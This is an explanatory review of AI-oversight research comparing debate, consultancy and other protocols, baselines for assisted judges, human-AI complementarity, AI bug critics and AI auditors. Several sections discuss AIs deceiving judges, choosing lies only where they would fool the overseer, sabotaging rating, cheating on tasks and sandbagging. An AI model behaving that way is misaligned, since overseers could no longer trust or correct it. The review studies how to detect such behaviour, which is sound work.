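They compared debate and consultancy with two simpler protocols. One was direct answering, where the ASD measures how much an AI would gain by arguing for the truth if the judge rewarded agreement with the judge's existing beliefs. In the other, which they call Propaganda, the judge reads one argument for one answer and can't ask questions. They use Propaganda as a simple model of RLHF.

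The last column below converts their results with the formula ½ + ASD/4.

| | ASD, Brier form | Average probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate came first in all four versions, which differed in the number of turns and in whether the debaters spoke simultaneously. But it led a judge with no help by only 3 to 5 percentage points on the converted scale. The researchers describe the experiment as small and call for more questions, judges and AIs.

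The consultancy result is more striking, because the judge did much worse after questioning an adviser than it did alone. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate, since Propaganda also used a single adviser but didn't let the judge ask questions. However, some of the difference could come from the prompts. The AIs in Propaganda had the same prompt as the debaters, while consultants had a separate one that made convincing the judge their sole goal.

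The average ASD can also be high even when lying scores better than honesty on some questions. If the ASD is 1 on 90 questions and −1 on the other 10, the average is 0.8, but a model that could recognise those 10 questions would learn to lie on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work should look at the worst cases, since a single piece of malicious code that gets past the judge could cause serious harm.

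### Will the reward for honesty last?

To predict what will happen with stronger models, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define an expected agent score, which measures how persuasive an AI is overall:

expected agent score = q × (score when arguing for the truth) + (1 − q) × (score when arguing for the falsehood)

Here q is the share of the time that the AI argues for the truth. Setting it to ½ gives the usual random assignment. The researchers instead let it depend on the incentive:

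q = 1 / (1 + e^(−ASD/β))

When β is close to zero, the AI always picks the side with the higher reward, so even a tiny reward for honesty is enough to make it argue for the truth. When β is very large, it picks at random. The paper uses β = 1, where an ASD of 1.4 means the AI argues for the truth 80% of the time, and an ASD of 0.3 means 57%.

AIs with a higher expected agent score also had a higher agent score difference (ASD) in debate, which would suggest that the reward for honesty grows as debaters become more persuasive. Propaganda showed the same pattern, but consultancy showed no consistent trend. This is weak evidence, since it comes from five AI set-ups.

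The formulas also partly guarantee the result for debate. If two copies of a model debate simultaneously, the ASD and the expected agent score both depend only on the probability that the judge gives to the truth. With negative Brier scores and β = 1, raising that probability from 70% to 80% increases the ASD from 0.8 to 1.2. The expected agent score also rises, from −0.43 to −0.36, because the AI is then more likely to choose the winning side. Both would rise even if the debaters were no more skilled and the questions were just easier to judge. Khan and colleagues' ratings avoid this problem because every debater argues for both answers equally often, against other models.

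### Dishonesty on request

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that the dishonesty was simulated, since the AIs argued for falsehoods because a prompt told them to. The scores are informative only if a model with its own reasons to deceive would behave similarly. Engels and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, and say that training models to be deceptive would be more realistic but was not possible for many of the models they used. Kenton and colleagues add that RLHF had trained their debaters to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending incorrect answers.

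All of these measures look better when the dishonest side is bad at lying. If GPT-4 had lied as well as the human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study, the difference between its honest and dishonest win rates would have been 34 points instead of 61.

It is also unclear whether these experiments involve lying. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, point out that a debater who defends a wrong answer is lying only if it believes the answer is wrong. They studied moral dilemmas and other contested questions with no ground truth. They asked four models for their opinions several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

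Models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinion. This supports the assumption behind debate, but it also suggests that part of the correct-side advantage in other studies may come from models believing the correct answer rather than from the answer being true. When a model is sincerely mistaken, the same effect would help the wrong side. However, when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against that model's opinion as better, particularly for clarity and relevance.

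Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after reading a description of the judge written to conflict with the model's opinion. The models tended to choose the side that the judge seemed to favour. A protocol that rewards agreement with the judge would strengthen this tendency, which leads to the truth only when the judge is already right.

Evidence from human participants suggests that arguing for the truth gives a single adviser a small advantage. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and then answered those five again. Advisers who argued for the truth were more persuasive only when participants had been very confident in their first answer.

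Participants learned to distrust a bad adviser, but only if they found out the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they trusted a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, the consistently wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. None of these conversations included an opponent, so the results aren't evidence against debate. But judges would never be told the right answer to questions that nobody can check.

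## Which baseline should the assisted judge beat?

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine tasks in 2024 and reported that it beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, on every one. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, whose team had introduced consultancy as a baseline, said that Kenton's team "didn't get positive results for debate" on the tasks without a text hidden from the judge. The two statements are compatible because debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy did, but on those tasks it was little or no better than letting the judge decide alone.

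Researchers compare assisted judges with four baselines:

| Baseline | Reason for using it | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Help that doesn't improve on the unaided judge is wasted | Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Bowman and colleagues |
| Assigned consultancy | It isolates what an opponent adds, and starts from the same 50% odds as debate | Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues |
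| Judge with all the information | It shows how much accuracy is lost when the judge has to rely on others for the facts | Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues |
| AI alone | If the AI is more accurate than the judge it helps, accepting its answers would be better | Jain and colleagues, Bowman and colleagues |

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call the unaided judge a weak baseline, though it is the most natural comparison. A judge who reads a debate about a hidden story has more information than one who sees only the question, so almost any source of quotations from the story would look like progress.

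Experimenters can compare an assisted judge with a fully informed one only where they created the information gap themselves by hiding something. Even then, the informed judge's accuracy may be an estimate. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each session whether the official answer was really correct, rather than having readers judge the questions with the story in hand. Counting arguable cases as half right, they estimated the accuracy at 92.5%. Judges in their human debates reached 84%, which is 8.5 points lower.

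### Nine tasks and four judges

In three of the nine tasks that Kenton and colleagues chose, the debaters see a text that the judge doesn't: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA where the text is an expert's explanation of the answer. In five others, the judge sees everything the debaters see. These are GPQA without the explanation, MMLU, school mathematics, PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) and TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit common falsehoods). The ninth, MMMU, has college-level questions about images.

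"On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs" used 128 questions from each task and kept two possible answers to each. Gemini Pro 1.5 played all the debaters and consultants, over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 judged questions with images. In consultancy, the consultant argued for the right answer in one session and the wrong answer in another. The study took about five million model calls across all its variations.

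Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on every task, although the paper is inconsistent about whether the difference on the image task was statistically significant. The comparison with direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
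| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, the difference was not significant either (p = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues think the middle two rows are the most informative. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so debate had no capability gap to make up for. That leaves one small gain and one null result. The gain's p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence because it is the only positive result among four judges.

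On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge, even a weak model like Gemma 7B, did best when it read the text itself instead of other models' arguments about it.

The same data therefore support very different headlines:

- Compared with a single assigned adviser, debate was better on all nine tasks.
- Compared with the judge alone, debate was better for three of the four judges when a text was hidden, and for one of the four when nothing was hidden.
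- Compared with a judge who had the text, debate was worse for all four.
- Compared with the AI alone, debate was worse for all four judges on the text tasks where nothing was hidden.

The last of these comparisons follows from the paper's results, though the paper does not make it. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself, direct answering was the same as the AI working alone, and debate lowered its accuracy. The three weaker judges were less accurate still.

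### Why a single adviser is easy to beat

Kenton and colleagues themselves warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say more bluntly that debate's win over consultancy amounts to finding that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. That finding doesn't show that the two sides need to argue with each other.

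Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated these effects with two stronger versions of consultancy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to persuade a judge about QuALITY stories, in one version as a debater and in another as a consultant. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that they had fine-tuned on human verdicts, partly because the original agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. They tested 433 questions:

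| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, right half of the time | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Debate beats the ordinary baseline by 9 points, but 7 of those come from hearing both sides. At most 2 come from the debaters' replies to each other, which the original argument for debate relies on. Even those 2 may come from differences in how the debaters and consultants were trained. Single-round debates, in which the debaters couldn't reply to each other, were just as accurate as two-round debates.

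Refutation could still work. The debaters were small models, and Arnesen and colleagues say the models may not have been meaningfully refuting each other. But comparing debate only with a single assigned adviser doesn't show whether debate exposes lies or merely supplies the missing half of the evidence.

Kenton and colleagues also defend debate in the comparison with the other baseline, direct answering. Developers train language models heavily on answering questions and choose training methods by how well the models do on question-answering tests. Judging a debate is much less familiar to the models. The judges may therefore have been better at using what they already knew than at using the debaters' arguments, and some training in judging might reverse the result.

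Their study of the judge's mistakes gives this some support. They read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case. The causes were more varied on TruthfulQA, where the dishonest side exploited an ambiguous question in half of the debates.

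The defence is plausible but untested. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on debates, and it became more accurate and better calibrated, but they compared debate only with versions of consultancy. A direct test would give a judge equal practice at answering questions directly and at judging debates, on tasks with nothing hidden, and then compare the two. Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* suggests that debate may need as much human feedback as developers now put into RLHF before it gives competitive results.

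### People, AI and the two together

The AI alone is often the hardest baseline to beat, and much of the research on it comes from outside AI safety. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed the 370 resulting differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

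Combinations of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). An experimenter who measured only the first difference would usually report a success, even where the person or the AI would have done better alone.

The outcome depended on who was stronger. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One research team in the collection had used the same design and an equally accurate AI on several tasks:

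| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, the prospects for oversight are poor, because in scalable oversight the AI is by definition stronger than the person overseeing it. Explanations and confidence ratings from the AI made no significant difference.

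Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that this picture is too pessimistic. They re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people received AI explanations without that feedback, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they received both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and no study had varied the feedback experimentally.

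Bowman and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every question, which may also help explain why they beat their model by about 10 points. A supervisor could practice this way only on questions with known answers.

### Complementarity in oversight tasks

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the AI alone as the baseline to beat in their fact-checking experiment. When people took over the cases where the AI was least confident, the combination beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, or by 3.6 points if they could see the AI's evidence. These gains were small but statistically significant, even though the people were less accurate than the AI overall. Seeing the evidence no longer helped more practised raters, but the combination still reached 90.3%, against 87.7% for the AI alone.

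The result has been hard to repeat on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used questions from nine sources, covering tasks such as answering science questions, understanding long texts and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time and the human-AI combination 69.3%, a difference of about four correct answers out of 952. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

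Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% with this help, but the AI alone scored 37.7%, so the assisted people beat it by less than one question out of the 122 tested. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong.

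*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports the largest test so far, with 3,957 items from eight datasets that include unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive models. It measures two quantities:

- C is the share of items on which people are right and the AI is wrong.
- M is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right.

Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the model would beat the more accurate of the two by the smaller of C and M. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. C was 12.7% and M was 15.5%, so a perfect choice between them would have reached 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help, actual methods of choosing averaged 0.3 points below the better single source, even after the researchers picked the best-performing rule for each combination.

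The study also shows that help can raise people's accuracy above the judge-alone baseline while making them less useful as a check on the AI. In one form of help, Gemini divided a question into parts and filled in most of the answers for people to review. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5% because people's answers became more like Gemini's. On the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Gemini was wrong on 36.6% of all questions, so C fell from about 13% to 8%, and the highest accuracy that a perfect choice between people's answers and Gemini's could achieve fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%.

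The best argument for comparing the assisted judge with the AI alone is that a judge who copies a better AI will always beat the unaided judge but can never beat the AI.

The main argument against it, that the AI might stop trying to be accurate, also applies to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' OpenTrust protocol. Losing to the AI alone on ordinary questions is a reason to doubt that a protocol adds accuracy, but not a reason to remove the overseer. Jain and colleagues similarly point out that AI raters might one day sabotage the rating process, no matter how accurate they had been.

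### Equal words, evidence and computing

Even after choosing a baseline, researchers may give one condition more resources than the other. Argument length is the easiest resource to control. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues let a lone consultant write twice as much per round as each debater. Kenton and colleagues allowed everyone 150 words per turn, so over three rounds a judge could read 900 words from debaters but only 450 from a consultant. The extra text probably doesn't explain debate's lead, because cutting both protocols to one round made no significant difference to accuracy.

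Debaters and consultants can write different amounts under the same length limit. In Michael and colleagues' study, human debaters together wrote an average of 1,319 of the 1,500 characters allowed per round, while consultants wrote 1,004. Yet the consultants quoted slightly more new text from the story (402 characters against 362).

Evidence is harder to equalise, and it may matter more. A judge who reads a debate gets both facts and arguments, while an unaided judge gets neither. A fairer test of the arguments would give the unaided judge the facts too. Khan and colleagues did roughly this by showing a model judge quotations without arguments, and the judge did better than with the full debate. Jain and colleagues found something similar with people. In one round of their study, on the sentences the AI was least sure about, unaided raters scored 69.3% and raters who saw only search results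 and quotations scored 73.3%. Other raters saw two complete write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a form of one-round debate, and did significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence.

Without this condition, researchers may credit debate with gains that a good search tool would have produced. But somebody has to choose the quotations, and a dishonest AI would choose misleading ones.

Debate and direct answering differ most in how much computation they use. In Kenton and colleagues' main comparison, each debater wrote four drafts of each argument and submitted the most persuasive. With two debaters making three arguments each, one debate took 24 drafts from the strongest model and six choices between drafts, while direct answering took a single call to the judge. The extra drafts made little difference to accuracy. Still, Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate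 between models was no better at reasoning problems than a majority vote over the same number of responses. A judge model that answered many times and took a vote would be a stricter baseline than one that answers once.

With human judges, the resource that matters is probably their time. Jain and colleagues' combination looks better on this measure than on accuracy alone, because people checked only about 15% of the sentences.

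The AI-alone baseline can have an unfair advantage too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the baseline AI could search the web on two of the datasets, but the AI advising people could not. People's failure to beat the baseline there may partly reflect worse advice.

### Matching the baseline to the decision

The right baseline is whatever would happen if nobody adopted the protocol. In a court or hospital where the law requires a person to decide, the baseline is that person working alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison for such cases. The help would be justified if assisted judges did better than unaided people who had the same time and access to the same documents.

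When a developer already uses a trusted AI to rate another model's answers, the baseline should be that AI working alone. Adding people is worthwhile only if they and the AI together outperform it on the same items. Those items should include some that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because a method that sends people only the items the AI is unsure about will never send them these.

To test whether opposing arguments expose falsehoods, a researcher needs to compare debate with a baseline in which the judge reads two consultants' arguments side by side, with the same total length and access to evidence as the debaters. If judges are more accurate with debate, by more than chance would explain, the exchange itself helps. Arnesen and colleagues' 2-point difference is the closest existing estimate of this effect, although a cleaner test would use the same trained model in both conditions.

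Comparing judges can't fully replace comparing the models trained on their verdicts. Experimenters could train two copies of a model on verdicts from the same judge, one on verdicts given after debates and the other on verdicts given without help, with equal judging time. They would then score both models' answers against the ground truth. A protocol that adds only a few points to the judge's accuracy could still produce a much better model if it removes the mistakes that training would otherwise reinforce.

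The hardest case is an AI that may be misleading its overseer. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the right answer to 84% of Kenton and colleagues' questions that involved neither images nor a hidden text, but it had no known reason to deceive. If a future model did, its developer would need to know how often judges reject its false answers, and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions would not help estimate that.

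## How often is the AI wrong, and which mistakes matter most?

In assigned consultancy, the adviser is wrong half of the time because the experimenters make it so. A deployed model chooses its own answers and is usually right. If an adviser is right on a share q of the questions, the judge's accuracy is a mixture:

accuracy = q × (accuracy when the adviser is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the adviser is wrong)

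In most studies of consultancy, the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. Changing that proportion can reverse whether consultancy or debate does better, because in debate the judge always hears both answers defended.

Take the human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study. Judges were right about 88% of the time with honest advisers and 60% with dishonest ones, against 84% in human debates. Consultancy matches debate when:

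0.88q + 0.60(1 − q) = 0.84

If advisers are right more than about 86% of the time, judges reach more correct verdicts with one adviser than with two debaters.

The effect is reversed when GPT-4 is the adviser. Judges were correct more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), so their accuracy would fall as GPT-4 became more honest.

| Share of the time the adviser is right | Human adviser | GPT-4 as adviser |
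|---|---|---|
| 50% (as in the study) | 74% | 80% |
| 70% | 80% | 78% |
| 90% | 85% | 75% |
| 100% | 88% | 74% |
| Debate, for comparison | 84% | 78% |

At 50%, debate wins with humans and loses with GPT-4. At 90%, both results have flipped.

The 86% crossing point is rough. If the 96 human consultancies split about evenly, the 88% comes from about 48 verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 97%. If the true figure is 79%, consultancy never matches debate, and if it is 97%, consultancy matches debate once advisers are right 65% of the time.

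The calculation also assumes that judges behave the same way whatever q is, which is doubtful. Participants in the study took turns as advisers and judges, so they knew that an adviser was as likely to be lying as not. Suppose a judge who starts at 50–50 hears a weak argument, decides that the adviser's answer is only 20% likely to be right, and rejects it. A judge who knows that the adviser is right 90% of the time should still accept the answer after hearing the same argument, because the argument divides the odds by four, from 9:1 to 9:4, which leaves the answer 69% likely to be right. Judges who trust the adviser more will do better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, so both the 88% and the 60% would change.

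### Letting the adviser choose

Letting an AI choose its own answer sounds unwise if it may want to mislead its overseer. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that it usually works better than assigning one, even if the AI is scheming and knows more than the judge. The method has three steps:

1. The adviser picks an answer and argues for it.
2. The judge estimates how likely that answer is to be right, and the adviser receives the estimate as its reward in training.
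3. After training, developers take whatever answer the adviser picks. The judge no longer gives a verdict.

If true answers are easier to argue for, an adviser earns more reward by picking them, so training pushes even a scheming model towards the truth. If false answers are more convincing, the adviser will learn to pick those instead. Roger responds that assigned consultancy wouldn't help on such questions either, and that a developer who could identify them should flip a coin.

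Roger also describes cases where open consultancy beats debate. In one, the judge's reactions are very noisy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true arguments convince the judge 60% on average and false ones 55%, but each figure varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points. A judge comparing one argument of each kind picks the true one only about 57% of the time. An adviser trained over many questions learns that true arguments are 5 points more convincing on average, so it always argues for the truth. In another case, the question requires a long calculation whose result nobody can guess in advance. A debater who works through it honestly will find that it supports the opponent half of the time, whereas an open adviser can do the calculation before choosing a side.

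The noise example assumes that arguments are equally convincing alone and side by side, which Roger calls somewhat unrealistic. A commenter on the post objects that this assumption removes the main benefit of debate. An AI could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge might accept whichever proof they saw alone, but could accept only one after seeing both. So on some questions, the truth may have an advantage in debate but not in consultancy. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate with very capable AIs, but thought that when the difference starts to matter is an empirical question. Roger gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with reinforcement learning, would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY, and a 50% chance that it would do so on GPQA's science questions.

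Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler setup in 2024, in which they didn't train the adviser and the judge still gave the verdict. The adviser chose the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 gave when asked the question directly. That answer was right on 88% of the questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions about images.

The open debates reused the assigned ones, which already had a debater for each answer, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Consultancy changed a great deal, because keeping only the sessions in which the adviser argued for the model's own choice cut the share of wrong advice from 50% to between 12% and 29%, depending on the type of task.

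That removed debate's lead over consultancy. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate. On other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with consultancy.

Judges did slightly better with consultancy when the AI had chosen the right answer, but much better with debate when it had chosen the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues report that in open consultancy, the AI convinced judges equally well whether its answer was right or wrong.

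A judge like that adds nothing, so open consultancy can score higher on accuracy just because the adviser is good.

### Wrong answers fall on hard questions

The mixture formula includes the judge's accuracy on questions where the adviser is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' comparison suggests that an experiment with assigned answers would overestimate this accuracy for an adviser that chooses its own answer. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer, judges did worse in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, although they did about equally well in both when the answer was right.

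Kenton and colleagues think question difficulty explains this. When experimenters assign the answers, the model gives wrong advice on easy and hard questions alike, and a judge has a good chance of noticing the error on the easy ones. When the model chooses its own answers, its mistakes are mostly on questions that are hard for it, and these tend to be hard for the judge too.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 questions are easy and 20 are hard. Judges reject wrong advice 70% of the time on easy questions but only 20% of the time on hard ones. They accept right advice 88% of the time on both.

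- With assigned answers, judges are right in 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 60% of the sessions with wrong advice.
- An open adviser gets every easy question right and half of the hard ones wrong, so q is 90%. The formula, using the 60%, predicts an accuracy of 85%.
- All of the adviser's mistakes are on hard questions, where judges catch only 20% of them. The true accuracy is 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 20 = 81%.

Consultancy's predicted accuracy is higher than debate's 84%, but its true accuracy is lower. With these numbers, advisers would have to be right 94% of the time, not 86%, for consultancy to match debate.

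A model that deceives on purpose could be worse still, because it could give false answers only where it expects to fool the judge. An experiment that assigns the adviser's lies at random can't measure how often a model would do this.

Hard questions also cause problems for debate when both debaters can choose which answer to defend. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, the second debater had to oppose the first, so one of them always defended the right answer. They suggested that letting both debaters choose freely, even if they chose the same answer, might make judges more accurate still. Elasky and Nakasako tried this on coding and reasoning tasks, and judges did worse with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing judges only the debaters' answers, without the arguments, worked at least as well as either protocol. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse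 whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this more likely.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, which the two researchers wrote with Naman Goyal, reports a more favourable result. Debate beat the baselines provided the weak judge was above a certain level of capability.

### Average accuracy or accuracy on the AI's errors

For someone using an AI today, average accuracy is a reasonable measure. A doctor or programmer who consults a model wants to make as many correct decisions as possible on the questions that come up in practice, given the advice the model actually gives. If the model is right 90% of the time, a protocol that helps only when the model is wrong, and causes confusion when it is right, may leave the user worse off. On this view, an experiment with q fixed at ½ doesn't measure what the user needs to know.

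A researcher on the consultancy experiments defended the fixed ½ in a reply to Roger, explaining that consultancy was meant for comparing ways of supervising, not for answering questions in practice. If the adviser were usually right, judges could score well in consultancy, but not in debate, by deferring, making any difference between the two protocols smaller and harder to detect. The researcher also suggested that developers using these methods would concentrate supervision on the cases where the model tends to fail, which would bring the odds back towards 50–50 anyway.

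The case for looking at errors separately is clearest in training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the most important thing for a weak judge is to notice when the stronger model is wrong. If the judge rewards wrong answers as readily as right ones, training may amplify the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 84% of questions, with invented acceptance rates for three judges:

| | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy | Wrong answers among those accepted |
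|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 84% | 16% |
| Accepts most answers, right or wrong | 90% | 90% | 77% | 16% |
| Suspicious but discerning | 80% | 50% | 75% | 11% |

The third judge is the least accurate, but it is the only one useful for training. The answers the other two approve contain the same proportion of errors as the answers they were given to judge.

But the third judge also rejects one right answer in five, which accuracy on the AI's errors doesn't measure. A judge who rejected everything would catch every error. Reporting only accuracy when the AI is wrong is therefore as incomplete as reporting only the average. If a study reports accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, readers can put in their own value of q, as long as they remember that errors cluster on hard questions.

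Elasky and colleagues average the judge's accuracy on correct solutions with its accuracy on incorrect ones. This is equivalent to setting q to ½ in the mixture formula, but the model still makes its own mistakes, so the hard questions stay in the sample. The average gives the two kinds of error equal weight, though one often matters more than the other.

### Faults caught and false alarms

Studies in which an overseer checks a single piece of work, such as a program or a research paper, usually keep the two errors apart from the start:

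- The catch rate, or recall, is the share of faulty items that the overseer flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the overseer flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really faulty.

The catch rate corresponds to a judge's accuracy when the adviser is wrong, and the false-alarm rate corresponds to the judge's error rate when the adviser is right.

An early example is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique programs written by ChatGPT. To know which bugs there were to find, they paid experienced programmers to insert subtle ones and describe them. The programmers were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

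The same programmers then compared several critiques of each altered program, without being told who had written them. They rated separately whether each critique caught the known bug, whether it left out any serious problem, and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the humans typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. The models also invented bugs, but people working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone while catching about as many real ones. Counting only the bugs caught would not have shown this improvement.

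Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore generated 28 candidate critiques for each program and chose between them using a score with an adjustable preference for length. Changing that preference let them balance bugs caught against false alarms without retraining the model. A single catch rate describes only one setting, and a critic can nearly always raise it by reporting more problems.

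The choice of bugs also affects the result. Inserted bugs were harder to spot and more severe, but people had invented them. The study's other test used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and that an earlier rater had noticed, so it excluded natural bugs that people overlook.

The study's best-known figure, a 63% preference, is less informative than the separate ratings because it combines bugs caught, false alarms and writing style into one number. According to the paper, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with natural bugs, but the announcement by OpenAI, where the researchers worked, gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT.

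How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the overseer is for. OpenAI later trained a reviewer for everyday use, with access to the whole codebase and the ability to run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how they decided which of its comments were worth showing to programmers. They wanted to maximise:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

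If an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, reading a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, then a comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being correct. If the bug would waste only 20 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%.

Trębacz and colleagues let their code reviewer miss more mistakes so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore or switch off a reviewer that raises too many. For the automatic checks used in training, they instead tried to catch as many mistakes as possible. They warn that a single checker used for both purposes may fail at both.

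Once an AI code reviewer is in use, nobody has a list of the bugs it should have found. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of one reviewer's comments. This rate is a rough guide to precision (the share of comments that are correct), but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

Studies also commonly report the share of errors a checker catches without reporting the same checker's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports that the best AI checkers of policy research went from catching about 30% of errors to 99% in eighteen months. The 99% comes from OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol, on test cases with a single error. The paper's precision figure comes from an earlier model.

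### When faults are rare

False alarms matter more as faults become rarer. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well AI models could find misbehaviour in records of AI agents at work. Human reviewers at METR, an evaluation organisation, had labelled the records. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

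If such an auditor checks 10,000 records, of which 1% involve sandbagging, it flags 80 of the 100 real cases and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 14% of its flags are correct. Its overall accuracy is 95%, lower than the 99% for an auditor that never flags anything, which is another reason to avoid plain accuracy here.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not yet good enough where people need to catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are right:

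share of faulty items = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the records, and (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) gives the correct 1%. The two rates have to be accurate, though. Assuming a false-alarm rate of 5.5% instead of the true 5% would lower the estimate to about 0.3%.

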